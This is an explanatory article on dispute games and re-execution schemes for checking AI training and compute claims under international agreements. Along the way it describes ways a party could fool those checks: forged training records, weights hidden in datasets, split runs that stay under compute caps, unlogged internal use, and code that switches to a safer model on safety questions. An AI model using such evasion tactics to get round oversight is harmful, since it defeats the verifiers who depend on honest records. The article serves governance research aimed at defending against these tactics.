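# Dispute Games for Verifying AI Agreements and Compute Use

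## What is a dispute game, and what would an AI agreement need to check?

A dispute game is a procedure for settling a disagreement about the result of a computation. When two parties run the same program and get different results, they compare their records to find the first step where the records differ, and a referee then checks only that step. Cryptographers developed the method for cloud computing, and several blockchain systems rely on it. Some researchers now want to use it to let rival states, AI companies and auditors check each other's statements about how they train and run AI models.

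Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of large AI models. Country A declares a training run, including its code, its dataset, and its size, say 100,000 training steps on 10,000 chips over three months. Country B suspects that A used forbidden data or trained for longer than it declared. B could check by repeating the whole run, but that would occupy 10,000 chips for three months, and B would have to do it again for A's next declaration. A small international inspectorate could not repeat even one run. With a dispute game, the body that decides between A and B would need to redo at most one of the 100,000 steps.

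A is the prover, the party that did the computing and makes a claim about it. B is the verifier, the party that wants the claim checked. The challenger re-runs A's work and disputes the result, and might be B itself or a laboratory that B trusts. The referee decides the dispute and may own very little computing power. The names prover and verifier are common in the field. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, also uses them and points out that some agreements would put each state in both roles at once.

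### Weights, checkpoints and hashes

A current AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training improves the weights in small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), works out how much each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and adjusts every weight slightly. The rule for adjusting the weights, called the optimizer, also keeps running values, so a developer who wants to stop and restart training has to save those along with the weights. This saved state, called a checkpoint, is large. A model with 8 billion weights at four bytes each takes up 32 gigabytes, and the widely used Adam optimizer adds another 64. The weights usually stay fixed once training ends, and running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

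The usual unit for this work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. The FLOP total of a training run is a rough guide to how ambitious it was, and some laws attach extra duties to models whose training passes a set total. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, names computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Large-scale AI work needs big clusters of specialised chips, which are easier to watch than data or algorithms. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

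A and B can exchange hashes of checkpoints instead of the checkpoints themselves, which are large and contain A's most valuable secret, the weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A party that hands over a file's hash therefore commits to that file, and cannot swap in another one later, without handing over the file itself. Hashing is also fairly quick. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a prototype dispute system for machine learning, took around 15 seconds on an ordinary processor to hash the weights and optimizer values of an 8-billion-weight model.

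A Merkle tree does the same for many files. The owner hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The root commits the owner to every file in the tree. To prove later that a particular file was in the tree, the owner supplies the file and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, about 20 of them for a million files. A data centre could in principle hand over a 32-byte root for a year of records and reveal only the record under dispute.

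### The first step at which two runs part

Suppose two bookkeepers add up the same column of 1,000 figures and reach different totals. An arbiter who doesn't want to redo the whole sum asks each for the subtotal at line 500. If the subtotals match, the bookkeepers diverged somewhere after line 500; if not, they diverged somewhere in the first 500 lines. The arbiter repeats the question at the middle of the remaining half, and after ten questions has found one line where both had the same subtotal before it and different subtotals after it. Doing that one addition shows who made a mistake there.

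Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, turned this into a protocol for computer programs in general. A client with a weak computer hires two or more cloud providers it does not trust and gives them the same job, which the paper calls refereed delegation. The bookkeeper's subtotal becomes the state of the machine, meaning everything in its memory and registers at a given moment. The providers send the referee hashes of these states instead of the states themselves.

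One run passes through states C₀, C₁, … , Cₙ and the other through C′₀, C′₁, … , C′ₙ. The runs start alike, so C₀ = C′₀, and end differently, so Cₙ ≠ C′ₙ. There must therefore be a step i where Cᵢ = C′ᵢ but Cᵢ₊₁ ≠ C′ᵢ₊₁. The referee finds such a step by repeatedly halving the interval, as the arbiter did. This takes 17 rounds of questions for 100,000 steps and 20 for a million, because doubling the number of steps adds only one round. The referee then obtains the state both sides agreed on, or just the part that the disputed step uses, checks it against the agreed hash, carries out that one step, and sees whose next state is right.

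A dispute game needs only one honest provider to give the right answer, whereas a majority vote needs most of the providers to be honest. Whichever intermediate states a dishonest provider lies about, the search ends at a step where the two providers agree on the starting state and disagree on the next one. The honest provider's states are all correct, so the agreed starting state is correct. When the referee runs the step, it gets the same next state as the honest provider, and the dishonest provider loses. With more than two providers, the referee can settle the disagreements pair by pair.

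The guarantee fails if every provider is dishonest. If the providers disagree, the referee will still expose all but one of them, as Arun and colleagues note, but it will accept a wrong result from the last. If they all report the same wrong result, no dispute arises.

The researchers also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, ran it on commercial cloud servers, and judged it practical for both the servers and the client. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes the same system and a one-round protocol for a narrower class of computations. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism later brought the method into wide use. They process transactions away from the main chain and accept the results unless somebody disputes them.

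The method was designed for ordinary programs and is hard to apply to neural networks, because a single state can run to many gigabytes and a single step keeps a powerful chip busy. Arun and colleagues therefore narrow the dispute past the training step to one operation inside it. Refereed delegation requires doing the work at least twice, but that is far less computation than a cryptographic proof of correctness, which they estimate takes 10,000 times as much as the work itself or more.

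An AI agreement differs from the cloud case in two important ways. The cloud client hires both providers, gives them the same job and already has the program and data. Country A did its training once, on its own machines, with code and data it would like to keep private, and somebody has to get access to enough of them to redo the work. The method also assumes that two honest runs of the same program give exactly the same bits. Runs on AI chips often don't, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round differently.

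The referee has almost nothing to compute, but B won't know whether there is anything to dispute until someone re-runs the work. B can check a sample instead if A commits to intermediate results. Suppose A publishes a hash of a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. B can then pick five of the 100 stretches at random, re-run each from A's checkpoint, and see whether it reaches the next one. This takes 5% of the original computation. B would miss the cheating about one time in three if A falsified 20 stretches, and 95 times in 100 if A falsified only one. Whether that is good enough depends on how much A would have to falsify to gain anything, and on what happens to A when B catches it.

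### What the parties would claim

A referee of this kind can only settle statements about computations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that many properties of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) are difficult to verify even for the people who built them. "This model is safe" is no use to a referee. "This model, given these test questions and this scoring code, got this score" might be. So an agreement that relies on dispute games has to express its rules as facts about what ran on which chips, and the claims it would need are of roughly four kinds:

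- How a model was trained: the developer used the agreed code and the agreed data, for the declared number of steps.
- Which model served an output: the model answering requests today is the one that passed the agreed tests, and the developer has not put a stronger one in its place.
- How much compute a party used, for one model or in total.
- That nothing else ran: the declared work is all the work.

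*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, gives three examples of similar claims: that certain chips run only inference, not training; that the model running on certain chips (for example, for a company's internal AI research) is a specific one that has passed certain tests; and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm building a pilot system for re-running AI work, so it has a stake in the idea, but it says its list is not definitive and asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them.

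Re-running works best for the first two kinds, because each specifies a computation that somebody can repeat. It can also verify part of a compute claim. Once B is satisfied that A ran the declared program, B can calculate its FLOP count from the model's size and the amount of data. This doesn't establish A's total compute, because A may also have run other programs.

That last claim is the hard one to check. A challenger can re-run what A declared, but has nothing to start from if A left a run out of its declaration. Harack and colleagues list the lopsided burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data centre capacity in another country. Amodo's inference-only example has the same problem. B could re-run every inference job on A's list, find each one correct, and still not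 know whether A trained a model between those jobs.

Dispute games cannot check some things governments may want to know. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the location of AI systems and the industry that uses them among the things a verification system might cover. A correct computation gives the same answer wherever it runs and whoever asked for it, so checking these facts requires other evidence.

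### Who would be checking whom

Of the three settings discussed for these checks, an agreement between country A and country B is the most demanding. Harack and colleagues compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states might be better off with a deal but neither will sign one if it cannot tell whether the other is complying. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles made more deals realistic. Satellites and spies can show that a state is building data centres and power lines, but they cannot reliably show what the chips inside are computing. The checked state therefore has to cooperate, and it may fear that the openness needed to prove compliance will make it less secure. The two states also have no higher authority to act as referee.

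Verification is easier, at least on paper, when a company faces a regulator or an auditor, because a law can compel the company to keep records and a court or agency can decide disputes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits as one route to verification, along with software audit trails, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection, and says that a developer's own reports do not replace outside checks. A regulator is likely to be short of both the chips and the staff needed to re-run a large training job. A dispute game eases only the chip shortage, and only if someone else does the re-running.

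Companies checking one another would have the opposite problem. The leading developers have the chips and the staff, but they would be especially reluctant to show a competitor their training code. They do have a motive to check one another. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported a growing consensus among the people building AI in America that progress may soon call for a slowdown, and that no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

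In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies made the same point in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,200, include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published by The Decoder, notes that they did not call for a pause. They also did not name a technique. John Schulman, chief scientist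 of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Dispute games are one candidate for those tools, but they may not be ready in time. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they consider workable needs purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified for themselves. Five years will probably seem too long to people who think automated AI research may be close.

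## How is a dispute over a training run narrowed to one operation?

Verde, a prototype by Arun and colleagues, extends the method of Canetti and colleagues to neural networks. Most of its designers work at Gensyn, a company that wants strangers to trade computing power online. It is meant for a customer who pays several strangers to train the same model and trusts none of them. The procedure also works for countries A and B if B, as challenger, has repeated A's whole training run and ended up with different weights. The referee must then determine whose weights are right without training anything itself.

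The search has two phases. Phase 1 finds the training step where the two runs first differ, and Phase 2 finds the operation inside that step.

### Phase 1: finding the step

In Verde, each side saves and hashes checkpoints of its weights and optimizer values only at intervals, and goes back to make more closely spaced ones if a dispute arises. Hashing after every step and sending the referee the full list would be slow for a large model. Arun and colleagues measured 15 seconds per hash for 8 billion weights, and at that rate a million steps would need 174 days of hashing.

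Suppose A trained for 1,000,000 steps, which kept 10,000 chips busy for three months. A and B each saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, so each has 100 of them. The search then runs as follows:

1. Each side sends the referee its 100 hashes. They match up to step 370,000 and differ at step 380,000.
2. Both sides load their checkpoint for step 370,000, re-run the next 10,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 100 steps. The new hashes match up to step 374,200 and differ at step 374,300.
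3. Both sides re-run those 100 steps and hash the result of each one. The hashes match after step 374,256 and differ after step 374,257.
4. Both sides re-run step 374,257 alone and record every operation in it, ready for Phase 2.

Each side has re-run 10,000 + 100 + 1 = 10,101 steps, or about 1% of the run. This takes about 22 hours on the same 10,000 chips. With N checkpoints at each level, the share to re-run is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, or about 1/(N − 1). Arun and colleagues put this share at under 6% for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1% for 100. They send all the hashes at once instead of halving the interval as Canetti and colleagues did, because 100 hashes fill only 3,200 bytes and sending them together is quicker than going through 20 rounds of questions.

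Saving more checkpoints shortens the dispute but takes more storage. For the weights of an 8-billion-weight model, the Verde team estimates a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. Including the optimizer's values would bring 100 checkpoints to nearly 10 terabytes. The same 100 checkpoints for a trillion-weight model, stored at the same precision, would take about 1.2 petabytes, which costs little compared with 10,000 AI chips.

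The team calls the hashing time negligible compared with training, and a party can hash checkpoints in parallel. The claim is plausible for 100 checkpoints, but the timings cover only the weights and optimizer values. Verde's checkpoint hash also includes the intermediate results of the step that led to the checkpoint, so hashing would take longer in practice.

A later Gensyn project, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), did hash every step and publish the hashes. It trained a model of 1.6 billion weights for 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, or about a fifth of the 27.8 days of training. A challenger can compare its own hashes with the published ones and go straight to the first mismatch, so the back-and-forth of Phase 1 is unnecessary. The team hashed on the ordinary processor, which meant copying the data off the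 AI chips each time, and expects hashing on the chips to remove nearly all of the delay.

### Phase 2: finding the operation

For a large model, even re-running step 374,257 is too much for the referee, so the search continues inside the step.

A training step consists of many smaller operations, such as matrix multiplications and additions. A computational graph represents each operation as a node, with arrows showing which operations use its result. The usual graph covers only the forward pass, so Arun and colleagues add the backward pass and the optimizer's update to cover the whole step. They also sort the nodes so that each comes after the ones whose results it uses, which gives both sides the same numbered list.

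While re-running the disputed step, each side writes a record for every node. The record contains the node's connections to other nodes, its operation and settings, and the hashes of its input and output tensors (blocks of numbers). Each side then hashes every record and sends the referee the resulting list.

The referee checks each list against the checkpoint hash that side submitted in Phase 1. In Verde, that hash is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are these node hashes. If A changes its account of the step between the phases, its list gives a different root and the referee detects the change. The referee then goes down the two lists to the first node where the hashes differ and asks both sides for the full record of that node.

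### How the referee decides

The two records must differ in the graph, an input or an output. Suppose a node multiplies a weight matrix W by an input x to produce y.

If the graph differs, one side's record has the wrong operation or the wrong connections. For example, A might have replaced a full multiplication in the declared model with an approximation that takes less compute. The referee knows the declared model, so it can look up which record matches without doing any arithmetic.

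If the two sides disagree about an input to the multiplication, the referee checks where that input came from. When it comes from the starting checkpoint, as W does, the referee asks each side for a Merkle proof that its version belongs to the checkpoint both accepted. Only the honest side can produce one. When the input is the result of an earlier operation, the referee asks for the record of that operation and checks which version of the input appears there as an output. Both sides agree on this record because the disputed node is the first on which they differ. A forbidden batch of data would also be caught as a disputed input, because its hash would not match the dataset that A declared.

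If only the output differs, the two sides did the same operation on the same numbers and report different results. This is the only case in which the referee has to compute anything. It gets the input tensors from the parties, checks them against the hashes both sides agreed on, and does the operation itself. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (1, 1). B reports (3, 7) and A reports (3, 8). The referee could do the whole multiplication, or ask both sides to split it by rows and then compute only the disputed second row, 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. Arun and colleagues note that extra phases can split an operation into pieces as small as the referee needs.

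Arun and colleagues estimate, from the size of the operations, that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most current language models, a matrix multiplication in the part called attention, splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory each, compared with 96 gigabytes for a full checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight model. In the example, one step occupies 10,000 chips for almost 8 seconds, or about 22 hours of work for one chip, and a hundredth of that is about 13 minutes. Their published timings cover the reproducible arithmetic on single chips, for models of up to 8 billion weights, but not a complete dispute.

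*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a similar two-party game for inference that narrows the dispute further, to a single artificial neuron. The referee only has to add up that neuron's weighted inputs.

### What a ruling guarantees

Verde keeps the guarantee of refereed delegation that, if at least one party is honest, the referee accepts that party's output. A lying challenger therefore can't overturn a correct training run, and a lying prover can't defend an incorrect one against an honest challenger.

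"Honest" here has to mean correct as well as truthful. If a faulty chip corrupts one number in A's run and B repeats the run properly, A loses just as if it had cheated. The referee can tell that A's result for one operation is wrong, but not why. The reason hardly matters to a customer choosing between two providers, but a state would want to know it before accusing another of breaking an agreement.

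If neither party is honest, a wrong output can win. Suppose A secretly used forbidden data from step 400,000 onwards, and the laboratory that re-ran the work for B did not carry out step 250,000 properly. The search stops at the first difference, step 250,000, which A carried out correctly, so the referee rules for A without checking step 400,000. The ruling shows that this challenger was wrong, but it does not clear the rest of A's run. A later, honest challenger could still win against A if the agreement allows a second challenge.

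The winner's options after a ruling also differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a client who hires an auditor to repeat a training run. If the auditor finds a divergence, the client can refuse the model, take the trainer to court, or dispute the finding if it suspects the auditor. B can't refuse A's model, because A already has it.

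### What Gensyn has built since

In August 2025, Gensyn announced Judge, a system for scoring the outputs of AI models. Several providers run the same scoring job, and if their results disagree, Verde finds the operation where they diverge, according to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*. The Verde team's poster *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* won the Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

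Gensyn's current tool for developers, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), only runs inference, on models of up to 72 billion weights. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE* that each run produces a receipt tying the output to the model, the prompt and the settings. Anyone who doubts the output can repeat the whole job and compare the results. REE doesn't search for a disputed step, presumably because a single inference job takes little enough compute to repeat in full. Gensyn's documentation lists its earlier products for training models across many people's machines as archived.

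OPEN-1B is the project closest to a checkable training run, but it has no dispute game either. Donaghy and colleagues published the code, the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, along with software that replays any single step on one machine. The software computes each of the 48 chips' shares in turn and adds up the results in the order the cluster used. A step that took the cluster 28 seconds would take one H100 roughly 20 minutes, and replaying the whole run on it would take about three years, so the team hopes that many volunteers will each certify a few steps. The team repeated some steps itself when engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and after each restart it compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals.

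### What the referee needs beforehand

Verde's referee starts with the program, the starting weights and the training data, and it relies on arithmetic that gives every honest party exactly the same results, bit for bit. The parties need all of these too, since they do the training. A cloud customer can easily supply them, but in a dispute between rivals, most of them have to come from the party under suspicion.

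A cloud customer chooses the program and hands it out before the work begins. *OVIG* (2026), a related scheme for outsourced training, uses a public task description that fully fixes the order of the data, so the provider and the checkers can both work out in advance how to replay any stretch of the run. Country A, however, writes its own program and wants to keep parts of it secret. Donaghy and colleagues point out that outsiders who use closed models such as Claude or Gemini can't know the models' architecture or how the training went. The program A hands over also has to be complete. If A's engineers change a setting during the run and don't record it, an honest re-run will diverge from the original at that point, and B will accuse A of cheating over a clerical error.

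The starting weights are easy to share if training starts from scratch. A computer generates them from a seed, a single number that determines every random choice (OPEN-1B used 42), and A could reveal its seed without giving much away. But developers often continue training an existing model, and then the starting weights are themselves secret. A's hash would commit it to those weights but would not show B how A made them. If the forbidden training happened earlier, B would have to check the earlier run as well, and so on back to a random start. The guarantee of the neuron-level game for inference also assumes that somebody committed honestly to the model's weights.

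Cloud customers usually bring their own training data. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the client commits to its dataset with a Merkle root before the provider starts. A referee needs only this root and the disputed batch, but a challenger needs all the data. Between rivals, A collects the data and computes the root itself, and may have good reasons to keep the data secret. A successful replay proves that A trained on the data it committed to, but somebody still has to inspect the data to see whether the agreement allows it. Users of Gensyn's prediction market, where AI models decide the outcome of bets, face a similar gap. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a bet on the price of oil, where the person who set up the bet looks up the price and types it into the prompt. Anyone can confirm that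 the model reasoned correctly from a price of $107, but the check would not catch a wrong price.

A customer can require every provider, by contract, to use the same software for reproducible arithmetic, such as Gensyn's RepOps library. Between states, however, A would have to accept the slowdown, about fivefold for OPEN-1B, throughout its own training for B's benefit. Both states would also have to trust the software. Parts of Gensyn's REE are proprietary, and a government is unlikely to run its most valuable training on closed code from a company in a rival country. The states would also have to keep old versions working, since Gensyn warns that some receipts from earlier releases may fail the check in the current one. *TAO* (2025) avoids the need for identical bits by letting results differ within a set tolerance for each operation. When the theoretical limits on rounding error are too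 loose to settle a dispute, a committee votes, and two rival states would have to agree on its members.

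## Which claims about AI could be settled by re-running the work?

A cloud customer fixes the program before any provider runs it, whereas country A writes its own program and runs it alone, in secret. Months later, A commits to a record of the code, data, checkpoints and final weights, and declares that this is how it made the model. Re-running the work tests whether the declared program produces the declared weights, but not whether A actually used that program or wrote it afterwards to fit weights it had trained some other way.

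Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a crude way to cheat a check that re-runs the declared training. Party A trains a model on forbidden data, hides the weights inside a harmless-looking dataset, and declares a "training" program that copies them over the starting weights. Party B re-runs the program and gets A's weights, bit for bit. B has nothing to dispute, and a referee who checked any single step would rule for A.

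Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, therefore want a record to be both faithful and unique. A record is faithful if the declared work gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could in practice produce it without doing that work. A dispute game tests only faithfulness. That is enough for a cloud customer, who gets exactly the right weights even if the provider found a shortcut to them, but B wants to know how A got the weights.

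### Five claims A might make

| A's claim | What a challenger would re-run | What a mismatch would mean | What no re-run can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model came from this declared run | All of the run, or random stretches between checkpoints | The record doesn't lead to these weights, because of cheating, a faulty chip or an unrecorded setting | That A originally made the weights this way |
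| This output came from this approved model | A random sample of logged requests | Another model, other settings or a later edit produced the output | That A logged every request |
| This cluster did only inference | A random sample of the cluster's logged jobs | At least one job was not what A declared | That nothing ran between the logged jobs |
| This run stayed under a compute cap | Stretches of the run, before counting its operations | B can't rely on a count based on this record | That A stopped training where the record ends |
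| No other run exists | Nothing, because there is no record to start from | Does not apply | The whole claim |

Even if re-running the training confirms A's claim, the record may not describe the model A uses. A could train two models, truthfully declare the harmless one, and use the other. Baker and colleagues would require a declared training history for every model that A uses for large-scale inference, so A would need a valid record for the model it actually runs.

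Checking outputs takes less compute, because each request uses very little. B picks logged requests at random, runs them through the approved weights with the same settings, and compares the results. But B can only check requests that are in the log. If a company answers the public with the approved model and uses a stronger one for its own research, it can leave the research requests out, and everything B re-runs will match. An outside customer who kept a prompt and its answer could ask for that one to be checked, but internal use has no outside customers. The declared program may also contain a trick. In another of Baker and colleagues' examples, the code switches to a safer model whenever a question is about safety. A re-run would repeat the switch, so B also has to examine the code.

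The claim that a cluster only does inference is harder to settle, because re-running a job confirms that job but doesn't rule out training at other times. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that data centres keep a registry of everything their chips do, and that inspectors re-run a fraction of it. To rule out training between the confirmed jobs, they suggest a physical limit. Inspectors would divide the chips into pods of about 128 and check that the links between pods are too slow for large-scale training, which has to move far more data between chips than text inference does. This requires no access to A's code, but it could interfere with permitted work on images or video, and researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower links.

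A could get round a compute cap without falsifying any step. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, A could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by declaring four runs of 0.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Every run would pass. To prevent this, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that every run start from random weights whose seed B can check. If an agreement still let A continue training old models, it would have to add the earlier compute to the total.

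The agreement also has to define which operations count. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ FLOP while its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer could honestly declare either number, and re-running the declared mathematics would not reveal how many operations the chips performed.

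B can look for undeclared runs only by adding up the verified work and checking whether enough chip time is left over to hide one.

### A correct record can still break the agreement

Baker and colleagues distinguish accurate declarations from compliant ones. A might openly declare that it has released a model to the public and hope B doesn't notice that A never got the required approval. Or A might truthfully declare a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences. In both cases, every re-run would match A's declaration, and a referee would rule for A on every step.

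Shavit lists properties that B could check once a record is verified, such as the total compute, the content of the data, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. Rules can combine these properties. For example, an agreement might say that a model trained to write code by reinforcement learning for more than a certain number of FLOPs must not score above a certain level on a hacking test.

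Deciding whether a dataset contains something forbidden is less mechanical, especially if A has disguised it. Baker and colleagues suggest several partial tests. B could compare the data's statistics with those of ordinary text or code, trace a random sample to its public sources, measure how well a known model predicts the data, or have an AI model read it. Each test has gaps. For example, A could have planted an encoded message in the public source beforehand. Requiring old datasets would make this harder, but A's models would then miss recent information.

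The rule itself may also not capture what the parties want. For example, Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on training FLOPs may not prevent harmful capabilities.

### From proving ownership to checking a rival

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of checking training by re-running parts of it. The original aim was to let developers prove that they had trained a model, for example when a thief claims it as their own, and to let developers who spread training over many untrusted machines check the work.

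In one scheme, the trainer logs the order of the data and saves checkpoints during training. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the training between them, and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the declared ones. A run can also start from an existing model if that model has its own valid proof.

The scheme relies on the thief not knowing the random starting weights or the order of the data in training. Jia and colleagues assume that the thief has the final weights, the model's design and even the full dataset. To fake a record, the thief might work backwards from the final weights to a plausible random start. Their analysis found that this takes at least as much work as training, and they count a forgery as a success only if it takes less.

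Other researchers have since shown that such records can be forged, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists developing a version that withstands deliberate cheating as an unsolved problem. The survey also mentions a method by Goldwasser and colleagues in which a verifier with little compute questions the trainer to test whether a model performs nearly as well as possible. This would help a customer, but B wouldn't learn from it how A made the model.

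Shavit applied the idea to agreements between governments in 2023 and explained why they are a harder case. A thief has to invent a training record, whereas country A has the true one and only needs to alter it. A thief also wants to avoid paying for training, while a state that wants a forbidden model might be willing to spend twice that amount on a convincing cover story. Shavit assumes, however, that A is a covert adversary, meaning a cheater who breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply.

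The most important addition in Shavit's scheme is evidence that A doesn't choose. Software built into each AI chip would interrupt the chip at random moments and save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, A would have to supply a training record that leads to exactly those weights, and computers that both sides trust would re-run parts of it. Since A can't predict when the chip will be interrupted, it can't swap in permitted weights beforehand. It also can't easily find another record that fits, because even a single chip's share of a large model has an astronomical number of possible values.

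Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose A does forbidden training on 1% of its chips, and each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, the rate Shavit assumes. If inspectors check about 240 random chips a month, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one with a hash from that training. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would need roughly 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The scheme is only guaranteed to catch runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a hash saved before A reached the limit doesn't show that A broke it.

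These guarantees depend on a reliable way to tell true records from forged ones. Shavit defines the requirements for such a test but does not supply one. The test must accept a true record almost every time and take the verifier no longer than some time J. Turning the true record into a substantially different one that the test would probably accept must take at least some time F. The aim is a small J and a very large F.

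Shavit offers partial defences. A could commit to its settings and data before training starts. It wouldn't yet know which weights the chips will record, so it couldn't invent a false account of training that ends in them. B could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that A submits its record without knowing how B will examine it. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes, and A can't commit to that data in advance.

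Chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these apart from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from the recording software, and the scheme would cover only the chips that A allows B to monitor.

Choi and colleagues (2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, which focuses on whether a developer used the data it declares. According to Baker and colleagues, it is meant to stop attacks such as gluing, in which A presents pieces of different runs as one continuous run. If only the last of 100 declared stretches jumps from a harmless run to the weights of a forbidden model, B will probably miss the jump if it re-runs only a few stretches at random.

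B can catch this by re-running a few stretches and applying a test that takes little compute to every stretch. B could subtract each checkpoint from the next and look for a sudden large change in the weights. B could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the batches that A says came just before it, since a model memorises the data it has just trained on better than data it has never seen. If a checkpoint shows no sign of this, A probably used different data. Choi and colleagues would also choose the starting weights and data order in a verifiably random way, so that A can't arrange the batches to steer the model towards weights chosen in advance. They backed some of these defences with experiments, but Baker and colleagues consider the testing so far limited.

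### Re-running as part of a treaty

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They extend partial re-running from training to anything in the registry, and imagine the United States and China checking each other. In November 2024, they thought data centres could start keeping suitable records in less than a year. They rated the re-running itself moderately feasible and expected it to take one to five years to develop. In their view, its main drawback is that A's code and weights have to enter the checking facility, and by then a government may guard them as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, still lists re-running as one option among several, alongside logging and measurements of power and network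 traffic.

Scher and Thiergart write that partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run. This is true of the run in the record, but it is true of the run that took place only if B can rule out a forged record. Baker and colleagues examine this problem in more depth than any earlier proposal. They list many constraints that a declared workload would have to satisfy, besides giving the same result when B repeats it.

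Some constraints tie the record to things outside A's control. The record would have to reproduce values that the chips, or devices attached to the data centre's network, saved during the run. B could also send A a random number partway through the run and require A to use it in the computation. A couldn't have prepared results that depend on the number before B sent it.

Other checks make a false record harder to construct. A might have to supply the optimizer's values and the model's intermediate results, all of which would have to match when B re-runs the work. B could also change some of the data or weights and see whether the outcome shifts as it should, or check whether the model improved with more compute at the rate normal for its kind.

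A further constraint limits the form of A's code, and would stop the trick of copying in finished weights. Training normally changes the weights by a rule of this kind:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Wᵢ stands for the weights at step i. Each g is a gradient, the result of the backward pass, and the function u is the optimizer. B would run this loop itself and let A supply only certain parts. A's code could then change the weights only through a gradient, and B could check the gradient with its own version of the backward pass. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting u to, say, 10,000 characters of code, which is too short to hide billions of weights. B could then concentrate on the forward pass, where A would still have some freedom.

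Baker and colleagues don't claim this is enough. They say it is unclear which constraints would rule out forgeries, and they would prefer a method with a theoretical guarantee to a collection of tests that happen to work. Any new attack would have to get past many constraints at once, but nobody has shown this is impossible.

One of the strongest constraints on falsifying a record is a lack of spare compute. If B knew that A had none, B could rule out the extra work needed to construct a false record. But to know that, B has to account for A's chips by adding up verified workloads, and the constraint is meant to support that same verification. The two checks can still reinforce each other, since a lie would have to fit both, but B can't complete either one first and then rely on it for the other.

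Several of these tests would also be hard to use in a dispute game. If a checkpoint has memorised its latest data less well than expected, A may have forged the record or used an unusual training method. A referee could confirm that B calculated the test result correctly, but there would be no wrong step to find. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that B first ask for an explanation and then investigate further. If doubts remain, B could demand more intrusive checks on part of A's work, a temporary pause of some of A's clusters, or partial penalties.

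## How would a data centre record its work so that a rival can challenge it?

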